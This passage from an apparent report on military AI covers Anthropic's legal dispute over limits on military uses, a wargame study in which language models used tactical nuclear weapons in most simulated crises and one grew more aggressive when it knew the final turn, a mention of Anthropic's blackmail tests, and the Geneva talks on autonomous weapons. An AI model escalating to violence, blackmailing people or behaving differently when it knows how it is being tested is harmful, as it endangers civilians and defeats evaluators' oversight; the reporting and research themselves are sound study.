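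Anthropic went to court, with mixed results, according to CSIS. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. By September, relations had improved enough for Amodei to sign the White House accord, though its checks do not settle which military uses a company may refuse. The June memorandum largely settles that question in the government's favour. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without prior approval. According to Crowell & Moring, it also directs them to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy.

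The government has a fair point about accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But a rule of "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and no US law specifically forbids autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one supplier. That is a good reason to buy from several companies, but the Pentagon could have done so without punishing the one it had.

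Neither side's argument depended on superintelligence. Anthropic, which also warns about future AI, was in this case asking for limits on current models. Its argument about weapons concerned how often these models fail, which testers can measure, and its argument about surveillance concerned how much they can already do.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave as national leaders. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and then chose one from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so a model could bluff.

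At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it knew which turn would be the last.

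The models used nuclear weapons as one step in trying to win a contest, and mostly stopped short of the worst step, so TechRadar's summary of such research, that AI "prefers the nuclear option", is too simple. As with Anthropic's blackmail tests, the models may just have been continuing a fictional story. Twenty-one games with three models are also too few to predict what newer models would do.

The deadline result is the most useful for a military planner. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have considered it safe, so a good record in one kind of exercise is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear weapons, but officers could ask one for advice during a crisis, when time is short.

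### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The current group of experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draft the elements of a possible instrument. Many countries favour banning weapons that people cannot adequately control and regulating the rest.

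Most governments want to go further than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that widened the discussion beyond Geneva. A year later, the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

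The talks would not have prevented the Minab strike even if they had succeeded, because people approve the targets that Maven proposes, and most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude such decision-support systems. The laws of war still apply to these systems and require commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But those laws were written for human planners and set no minimum time for a person to review a machine's proposal.

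### Two opposite errors

A grand label could lead people to trust present systems too much. An officer who believes that a "Super Intelligence" has ranked the targets may feel less entitled to overrule the ranking than one who knows that image-recognition software and a language model produced it from a database last updated years ago. This effect is plausible but unproven. The Iran strikes took place more than six months before the renaming, so any over-reliance then had other causes, such as speed, staff cuts and faith in the technology. Researchers could test the effect by giving officers identical proposals, some wrong, under the two labels and counting how many they approve.

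There is also little evidence of the opposite error, neglecting present dangers while preparing for future ones. It could plausibly happen in a ministry, where the people who plan for a race to superintelligence might otherwise be repairing target databases. But replacing the 1980s database was years behind schedule long before superintelligence became a popular subject, and no report links Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection with worries about future machines. More than 160 members of Congress asked about Minab within weeks.

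People can also distrust AI too much. Albergotti's sources and some of the targeting experts in the *Los Angeles Times* think that more automation could have saved the school, for example by comparing new satellite pictures with old ones or checking each target against a public map. These are modest uses of AI that existing software could easily handle. Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not build them.
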